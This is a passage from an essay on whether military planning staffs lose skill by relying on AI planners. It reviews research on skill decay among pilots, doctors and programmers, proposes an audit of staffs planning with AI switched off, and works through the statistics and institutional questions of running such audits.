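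The researchers also gave the pilots a faulty altimeter and secretly turned off the warning system. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. A planner might sense that the machine's estimate of a crossing time is too short and still carry on without recalculating it.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could only infer the decay. All 16 reported considerable training in the older method of navigation, and none had practised it recently. The researchers cite a 1971 experiment that supports this inference. After four months without flying, its pilots had kept most of their manual skill but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and making mental calculations.

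Flight planning is even closer to a staff's work. In the experiment reported in *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*, all participants first planned a flight by hand. One group then did three practice sessions by hand, another alternated between hand and automation, and a third used only automation. Sessions were two weeks apart. When everyone planned by hand again at the end, performance had fallen most in the automation-only group and least in the group that had practised by hand. The automation-only group also found the work hardest. In a thesis on this research, *Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz (2018) identifies calculation and estimation as particularly vulnerable.

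Military staffs constantly calculate and estimate things like how long a brigade needs to cross a river or how much fuel it will burn. In the experiment with flight planners, watching software produce the figures did not give them enough practice to keep the skill. But their task had a known form, and the experiment did not test whether they became worse at thinking of a different plan.

### Learning with a machine that can do the work

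Beginners may lose more, since they have no earlier skill to fall back on. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks using a software library they had never used. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about 15 percent of the total (the paper says 17), and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The widest gap was in finding errors in code, a skill people also need to check an AI's work.

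Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. Scores within the AI group varied by much more than this 17-point difference, depending on how people used the AI.

| What people did with the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
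| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as the group without AI. They ran into many errors but fixed them on their own. By analogy, a captain who asked an AI planner how engineers judge a damaged bridge could still learn to plan, but would probably learn less by asking for a finished plan.

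These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so the more curious or capable may have asked the better questions. Participants took the quiz right after working with the library for at most 35 minutes, so it is weak evidence about their skill a year later. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss from newer AI agents, which need less thought from their users.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a similar split in a much larger dataset, which follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the teams for two major international contests. Of the users who began in the AI era and reached one of these contests, those whose practice had shifted most towards the AI pattern tended to do better than the others when working without AI. The researchers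 think qualifying for the contests filters out people who let AI do their practice for them. The data can't show how much of the difference AI caused.

Some learners appear to gain skill from training with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies without it than doctors who trained conventionally. The study had only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes from controlled experiments that AI often improves people's immediate work while their later unaided skill stays flat or falls, depending on how they use it. It does not treat this as proof that AI is eroding learning across society, because companies' data on AI use record what people produce,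 not what they learn.

### Whether freed time goes into judgment

Officers who favour AI argue that drafting is the least valuable part of their work. In their Modern War Institute article, the brigade officers from the 101st Airborne add that handing it to AI frees them for work no machine can do adequately, such as visualizing the fight and accepting risk. Others argue that officers learn to do these things by drafting. Someone who has worked out fuel consumption for twenty plans will sense that a figure is wrong before finding the mistake.

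Both views have some support. A lot of drafting, such as copying unit names or arranging slides, teaches nothing about war. In a trial run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people without AI lost time on details of the programming language unrelated to the new library. The researchers gave everyone hints about those details in the main experiment, so that the remaining difficulty was the part worth learning. A headquarters could likewise let AI format an order while officers write the estimates and assumptions themselves.

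When automation frees people's attention, they may not spend it on the task. Cockpit automation is supposed to free pilots to follow the progress of the flight. When Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about, their minds were on something other than flying 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7 percent without automated help. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The wandering may not have caused the errors, since a pilot who navigates poorly might also be less interested in navigating.

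A busy staff would more likely lose the hours saved on drafting to urgent work than to daydreaming, but either would undercut the brigade officers' argument. The argument also fits those officers better than their successors, because they had learned to plan before they had the tools and could recognise a wrong travel time.

### What carries over to a planning staff

People plan less often than they do any of these tasks. Most of the Norwegian doctors did at least 100 examinations before AI arrived. A planner might work on six full plans in a two-year posting, so the skill may be weak even before AI arrives. That would make it easy to blame a loss of skill on the wrong cause. If AI drafts five of the six plans, the planner has only one left to learn from.

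Planners also get feedback slowly, while a programmer sees an error message within seconds. Headquarters never carry out most of their plans, and when they do, nobody finds out how the rejected options would have gone. A captain who overlooks the southern bridge may never learn that it was usable. AI could help with this. In the Staff College's November war game, it let officers play more turns, and each turn showed them consequences of their plan. The extra turns give officers more practice, as long as they wrote the plan themselves and think about why it failed.

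Planning is also a collective skill. A staff can still estimate bridge loads if one engineer remembers how, so it need not lose an ability when some of its members do. However, officers also need to know who must tell whom about a late fuel convoy, and they learn that by working together. If each section gets its answers from the AI planner, the staff could forget how to combine what its officers know, even if every officer remains competent. The experiments on doctors, pilots and programmers did not measure this loss of coordination.

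The pilots' loss of overview and the programmers' weakness at finding errors seem most relevant to planners. The size of the Polish decline is no basis for estimating how much skill planners might lose, because spotting a growth on a screen has too little in common with devising a plan.

### What staff colleges now teach

The Army's Command and General Staff College teaches the foundations of planning before it adds AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (2025). Its students also build tools, and in the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, Major Anthony Joyce, an instructor, describes turning the school into a "no-code AI software development hub". Joyce says it took little more than a week to create an AI-enabled war game. Building a game may teach a student a good deal, since somebody has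 to decide how the software should treat fuel or losses, and students who only play it get less practice at making those decisions.

The Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2026) describes the school as a place where students can experiment with AI on unclassified material without having their views attributed to them. This should make it easier for students to admit that a tool failed or that they could not do the work without it. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports on an AI tool called GARF that helps instructors give students more personal feedback, with the instructor's own experience as a check.

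Colleges also have to reconsider how they judge students. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026), faculty panels gave the college's final oral examination to four commercial AI systems that had not been given the core course materials. All four passed. An essay written at home is therefore weak evidence of what an officer can do alone, and an in-person examination is a better test. Telling students not to use AI may not be enough. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next run despite stricter warnings. However, they were paid online workers, and officers risk more by cheating.

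In *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, Hochfellner (2026) argues that training in campaign design is not yet systematically structured to develop competence with AI. Hochfellner recommends simulated planning exercises with compulsory pauses for reflection, to reduce automation bias and strengthen independent judgment. The pauses could help students question a machine's plan, but students would get no practice in making a plan unless they also had to draft something before seeing the machine's.

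Teaching the foundations first should help planners form the skill, but it probably won't stop the skill from decaying after graduation. Casner and colleagues conclude from older research that thinking skills need frequent practice however well people first learned them. Aviation rules reflect this. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly on instruments, which takes more thought, after only six months. A headquarters could similarly require each planner to write a problem statement and the main estimates by hand at least twice a year.

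## Testing whether a staff can plan without AI

Only a test can show whether a headquarters could still produce a workable plan without AI. A rule that every planner must work by hand twice a year would show only who had practised. Armies already test their headquarters, and some now jam the networks those headquarters run on. But no published US Army or NATO rule appears to require a staff to plan with its AI switched off, although individual units or classified instructions may require it.

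### How armies evaluate headquarters

Armies test headquarters mainly in command post exercises, in which a real staff fights a simulated war. The US Army's Mission Command Training Program runs up to five ten-day exercises a year, called Warfighters, for corps and divisions. It held four in fiscal year 2024 (Center for Army Lessons Learned, *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations*, 2025) and five in fiscal year 2025 (Mower, Sabella and colleagues, *FY 25 Mission Command Training Program*, 2026).

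Experienced officers watch each exercise, coach the staff and write up common faults. In 2024 they found that staffs often left their backup plans underdeveloped. Staffs also tended to plan the fighting first and assume that the logistics planners would adapt. These findings are useful for training, but they don't include scores that can be compared from year to year.

AI is already part of military staff exercises. *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026), written for V Corps, describes the corps's use of Maven in a Warfighter exercise in March 2026. It reports faster decisions and does not mention any period in which the staff worked without Maven.

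The Army scores units with training and evaluation outlines, each of which sets out a task, the conditions under which the unit must do it, and the standard it must reach. An evaluator marks every step "GO" or "NO GO" and then rates the whole task on a scale from untrained to fully trained. The guide announced in the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes fourth TC in series* (2025) includes a matrix for making the conditions harder. The Army could add "no AI planner" to the conditions for a planning task without creating a new kind of evaluation. The stated conditions are typically those for the highest rating, according to the U.S. Army's *Training and evaluation outlines = a starting point for assessments*, so a staff would then have to plan without AI to earn the top rating.

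Army training ratings are too coarse to reveal a gradual loss of skill. Foo (2019), in *Training and Evaluation Outlines (T&EO)*, recalls a database of ratings that the Army once kept at one of its training centres. Evaluators had rated most company tasks as untrained, so the ratings barely distinguished one unit from another. Observers often filled in the checklists long after the training ended. In Foo's 2015 survey of 106 officers and sergeants, only about 40 percent of those who answered said they used the outlines at least 60 percent of the time. Use has probably risen since, because the Army now requires the outlines for a unit's most important tasks.

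NATO has its own scheme for land headquarters, the Combat Readiness Evaluation, in which outside evaluators judge a staff against common standards during an exercise. NATO publishes little about those standards, so it is harder to tell what they require of a staff that uses Maven.

### Jamming a network does not remove the AI

The closest thing to a test without AI is a degraded-mode exercise. The largest recent one was Ivy Mass, which the 4th Infantry Division held in Colorado in May 2026 to try out the Army's new command and control system. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* describes 11 cyber teams and about a dozen high-powered jammers attacking the division's network. The interference was real, whereas in many exercises a referee just tells a unit that it has lost its radios, but domestic rules prevented the Army from jamming GPS itself.

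Exercises like this test whether a staff can communicate, and a staff could pass with its AI planner running throughout. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) mentions "edge compute devices" among the things that contractors may add to the new system. These are computers that units keep nearby so that they don't have to rely on a distant data centre. They are a sensible precaution, but jamming will disable less of a staff's AI as more of it runs on them.

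In Ivy Mass, the opposing force did better by weakening the division's communications than by cutting them off. Soldiers who knew they were being jammed took countermeasures, while those who thought their equipment was faulty wasted time trying to fix it. Similarly, an AI planner that loses its feed of new reports may go on producing fluent plans from old ones, and the staff would see no reason to switch to planning by hand. An audit could include a version in which the planner stays on but stops receiving new reports at a certain hour.

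Other services run similar exercises. SIGNAL reports that the US Air Force's Heavy Rain 25, held at several places in Europe, included the loss of networks and radio links. But units don't always improve after such exercises. According to the U.S. Army's *Armor in a Space-Contested Environment*, all nine brigades that trained at the National Training Center in 2024 received nearly identical advice about coping with the loss of satellite services. Brigades that came back a year later often repeated their mistakes.

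Some commanders already want their staffs to practise without AI. Colonel Ryan Bell commands the brigade of the 101st Airborne whose staff would not let AI write courses of action. DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put 'steel' between soldiers and the breach* (2026) quotes him saying of new technology that soldiers "still have to be able to fight without it". Bell's planners, writing for the Modern War Institute, urge other staffs to identify which tools work over a poor connection and to rehearse planning without them. For now this is only advice, so a busy commander can put it off.

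### The Navy brings back the sextant

The US Navy dropped a skill that a machine had replaced, then tried to recover it. The skill was celestial navigation, which means working out a ship's position from the angles of the sun and stars. After satellites could do this, the Navy's university training corps stopped teaching it in 2000, and the Naval Academy followed in 2006, according to Maritime Professional's *USN Cites Modern Threats to (again) Start Teaching Celestial Navigation*. The fleet also ended its training in 2006.

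The Navy brought back celestial navigation training because it feared cyber attacks on electronic navigation. "There's no backup," Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers of the Naval Academy said in KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. Training for ships' navigators returned in 2011, and classes at the academy resumed in the summer of 2015. The class of 2017 was the first in many years to graduate with a basic knowledge of celestial navigation. The Navy reported that nearly 600 midshipmen learn some of it on summer cruises each year.

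The recovery was slow and incomplete. Eleven years passed between the academy's decision to drop the subject and the graduation of the first students to study it again. A U.S. Senate (2016) letter, drafted that July, complained that the Navy still did not require basic celestial training for enlisted sailors or up-to-date paper charts aboard every ship.

The Navy's published results are mostly counts of people taught, and don't show how well a crew would navigate if the ship's satellite receivers failed. The Navy could find out easily, because an officer can compare a sextant fix with the satellite position. There is no known right answer to compare a plan with, so an audit of planning needs judges.

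### What pilots must practise and what airlines may skip

Aviation regulators have tried both compulsory training and encouragement. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand. After several accidents, including the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 that July, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, examined how well the FAA was overseeing pilots' hand-flying skills.

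The FAA estimated that pilots used automation for 90 percent of flight time. But it lacked a sufficient process for assessing their manual skills, according to AINonline's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016). Auditors visited nine airlines, two of which actively discouraged pilots from flying by hand in normal conditions, according to PBS's *Government not ensuring airline pilots’ skills are sharp*.

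The FAA has since made part of the practice compulsory. Its 2017 alert to airlines, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, lists manoeuvres the agency had added to required training, such as recovering from a stall and flying an instrument arrival by hand. Pilots must practise the most dangerous ones in a full flight simulator. The alert encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on everyday flights but does not require it.

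It is unclear how much the encouragement achieved. The FAA later drew up a questionnaire, *SAFO Survey for Training*, to ask 324 respondents what they had done about the alert. *Manual Flight Operations* (March 2024), from RASG-PA, an air safety group for the Americas, still recommended more practice. An army that merely advises its staffs to rehearse without AI should expect the same uncertainty. The simulator rule is a better model because an instructor watches the pilot do the task. But pilots keep their steering skills fairly well and lose track of the flight more easily, so a planning audit should concentrate on thinking rather than on filling in order forms by hand.

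### An audit, step by step

An audit of planning without AI could work as follows.

1. People outside the headquarters write a fresh scenario, with an order from above, maps and raw intelligence reports. The staff has never seen the problem.
2. The auditors give the same material to a separate copy of the headquarters' AI planner. They run it several times and store its options where neither the staff nor the working system can read them.
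3. On a day the staff doesn't know in advance, the auditors switch off the AI planner and every chatbot, and lock any files that contain earlier AI drafts. Radios, maps, spreadsheets and email stay on.
4. The auditors announce a time limit, which is the same for all headquarters of that type.
5. The staff writes its own problem statement and list of assumptions from the original order. The auditors take a dated copy before the staff drafts any plan.
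6. When time runs out, the staff hands in at least one COA with its main estimates, such as crossing times and fuel.
7. A clerk puts the human and machine plans into the same format and labels them at random. Judges who don't know the source grade each plan for viability. A second group lists each plan's main idea and key assumptions, and the auditors use these lists to see how far the staff's plan differs from the machine's.

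The auditors should remove only AI. If they also took away the maps and email, a failure would not show what the staff had depended on. They should lock old drafts so that an officer cannot copy last month's AI-written assumptions into the new plan.

The time limit should put the staff under pressure but leave a competent staff enough time to finish. On the schedule that Bell's brigade kept with AI help, mission analysis and COA development would take about half a day, so a brigade might get 12 hours to finish a COA. Staffs that have never used AI should try the scenario first, and if half of them run out of time, the limit is too short.

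Judges can grade viability with the Army's tests for a course of action, except distinguishability, which requires comparison with the machine's plans. A five-point scale with a written description of each grade would reveal more than "GO" or "NO GO". When Foo wrote, the Army was already developing such scales for company tasks.

Comparing staff plans with the machine's over many scenarios can suggest whether staffs have adopted its patterns. But a staff should not pass this audit just because its plan differs from the machine's, since the machine's answer may be right.

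### Two abilities that need separate tests

A headquarters that can plan during an AI outage may still be unable to produce a rival option when the AI is working. In an outage, all 14 planners are available to plan by hand, none of them has seen a machine's answer, and the commander expects the work to take longer. On an ordinary day, the headquarters has to spare a few people from urgent work to produce a rival option. They must avoid or resist the machine's framing, then present a rougher plan beside its polished one.

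A staff could pass the outage audit with a sound plan for crossing in the north, then a month later, with the AI planner back on, offer its commander only three northern crossings. The planners would still know how to plan, but nobody would have had the time or the confidence to look for something different.

A staff may also pass the rival-option test but be unable to plan without AI. Three experienced planners may spot the southern bridge while their colleagues work with the AI. If the AI then fails, the logistics section may be unable to calculate fuel by hand, leaving the headquarters unable to turn anyone's idea into an order.

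A rival-option test keeps the AI planner on and the workload normal. It should use a scenario for which an expert panel has found a good plan that the AI planner misses. The auditors then record whether the headquarters produced a viable option with a different main idea or assumption, and whether that option reached the commander. They should not ask for a rival option, because a staff that produces one only on request will probably not do so in routine planning.

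A staff that fails the outage audit needs practice at planning by hand. A staff that fails only the rival-option test may instead need more people, or a commander who insists on seeing a second plan.

### Why a single inspection shows little

Suppose 90 percent of staffs could produce a viable plan without AI before they came to rely on it, and only 70 percent can now. The failure rate would have tripled, but most staffs would still pass, so one inspection could easily miss this serious decline.

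Suppose a healthy staff has a 90 percent chance of passing each audit, a weaker staff has a 70 percent chance, and the two possibilities seem equally likely beforehand. A pass raises the probability that the staff is healthy only from 50 to 56 percent. A failure is more informative, raising the probability that the staff is weaker from 50 to 75 percent. But a weaker staff would still pass five audits in a row about one time in six.

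Detecting the decline reliably means comparing two groups of staff exercises. The standard formula for the number needed in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1−p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is 0.90, p₂ is 0.70 and p̄ is their average, 0.80. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when there is no real difference in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the decline if it is real. The answer is 62 exercises in each group, or 124 in all. At five Warfighters a year, with one headquarters audited in each, that would take about 25 years. With three headquarters in each it would still take more than eight, and by then the AI planners would have changed many times.

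The formula also assumes that the exercises are independent. If auditors test the same headquarters four times, the results will resemble one another because the same people take part. If the correlation between those results is 0.3, each group would need about 118 exercises instead of 62.

If the quality of plans follows a bell curve, a fall in the pass rate from 90 to 70 percent corresponds to a fall of about 0.76 standard deviations in quality. An audit that measures quality directly with graded scores needs far fewer exercises to detect that fall than one that records only passes and failures.

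| Design | Exercises needed |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, two groups of different staffs | 124 |
| Pass or fail, with each headquarters tested four times | About 236 |
| Graded scores, two groups of different staffs | About 58 |
| Graded scores, the same staffs before and after they adopt AI | About 32 |

The last row is for 16 staffs that each take two audits, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between a staff's two scores. The advantage of this design is that each staff serves as its own comparison. However, the first audit has to take place before the staffs adopt AI, and many have already begun adopting it. Officers also change posts every few years, so a staff may have few of the same people by the second audit.

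Early testing also matters because staffs were losing planning skill before they had language models. The U.S. Army's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, an older handbook, reports that observers had seen a "significant loss of unit ability" to carry out the process in detail over the previous decade. If the Army first tests its staffs in 2030 and finds them weak, it won't know whether AI was responsible. The pilot headquarters that Richards and Arrington propose could supply some early scores, but only from one place.

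Tests of rival options need more exercises, because fewer staffs will pass. Detecting the same 20-point drop, here from 50 to 30 percent, takes about 93 exercises in each group. No single command could run that many, but armies could pool their results if they used the same scenarios and scales. An individual inspection is still worth doing because it shows a staff what it got wrong, but it can't show whether staffs in general are getting worse.

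### Rehearsal and training days

A headquarters that knows an audit is coming will prepare for it, and some of that preparation is welcome. If planners spend a day each month working by hand because they fear a bad score, the audit has already achieved much of its purpose.

Other preparation would improve the score without making the staff better at planning. A headquarters might keep three older planners who can work without AI and send them to every audit. It might also reuse an order from an earlier exercise, or prepare a stock rival plan, such as "go round the other side", that looks different from whatever the machine suggests. To counter this, auditors can test whoever is on duty, draw scenarios from a large and partly secret collection, and count a plan as a rival only if the judges find it viable as well as different. They should also check that nobody is using a chatbot on a personal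 phone.

Complete surprise is impractical for large exercises. The Army schedules its Warfighter exercises at a conference held twice a year, so every staff knows the dates well ahead. The auditors could still keep the day of the audit secret and switch off the AI on, say, the fourth or seventh day of the ten-day exercise, but this might leave subordinate units waiting for orders and spoil their training. A less disruptive test would give the plans cell a separate problem to solve without AI for a day while the rest of the headquarters carries on, although it would not show whether the other sections can support a plan without AI.

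An audit that occupies 14 planners, two auditors and three judges for one day takes 19 person-days, not counting the time to write the scenario. The full set of 124 pass-or-fail audits would take 2,356 person-days, or roughly ten and a half years of one person's work. The design with 16 staffs would take 608 person-days. Either total is small for an army, but the time would come from staffs that are already short of it. Reserve units would be the most affected, because they have so few training days. *The WFX Dilemma* (Peters, Maasberg and Cipolla, 2025) reports that this shortage already puts them at a disadvantage under the compressed planning schedule of a Warfighter exercise.

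According to Small Wars Journal, having language models play the higher headquarters would let units train on their own schedule without tying up other organizations, and the Army's staff college did this for 61 students over two weeks. The same arrangement could make extra practice sessions easier to hold. For the audit itself, people should write the order and answer the staff's questions, so that no model frames the problem.

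### Who would run the audits

A headquarters could test its own staff, but its commander would have an interest in a good score. Within the US Army, the Mission Command Training Program is the natural choice to run the test because it has trained observers who already watch corps and division staffs at work. However, the Army has committed itself to using AI in its headquarters, and the program's observers may be reluctant to report that this use has weakened the staffs they coach. Judges from another service or an allied army would make the scores more credible.

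The Pentagon also has an independent testing office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Congress created it in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Because it evaluates equipment, it would need a wider mandate to audit a staff's planning skill. But when it tests an AI planner, it could also examine what happens to a staff when the planner fails.

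The office has much less capacity for this than it had in early 2025. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo that Hegseth signed on 27 May, limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. That cut the office by about half, from 94 staff according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Official figures for authorized civilian posts, in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), show a deeper cut followed by a partial recovery.

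| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authorized civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Posts for land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |

"Halved" is therefore an accurate description of the change in civilian posts by January 2026, but the first cut removed two-thirds of them. In a letter to Hegseth (U.S. Senate, 2026), members of the armed services committees give the starting figure as 126. They also cite GAO, whose published table adds up to 89.

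The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in the same fiscal year. Its remaining staff told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the Pentagon stopped work on a support contract. In his memo, Hegseth said the cuts would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year. After these cuts, the office is unlikely to volunteer for a new kind of audit, and the land warfare team, with five posts, could hardly staff one.

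More realistically, the Army's training program could run the audits, and judges from outside the Army could score the plans. GAO could then check whether the audits take place and whether the Army acts on the findings, much as the transportation auditors checked the FAA. GAO has no planning staff, but it would not need one for this role.

People outside the Army would also need to see the results. The scores of individual headquarters should probably stay secret, because an enemy could use them to choose which staffs to cut off from their AI first. Pooled figures would reveal much less, and Congress could use them to decide how many planners to fund. The test office used to publish unclassified annual reports that could have included such figures, but by the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of them from the office's website.
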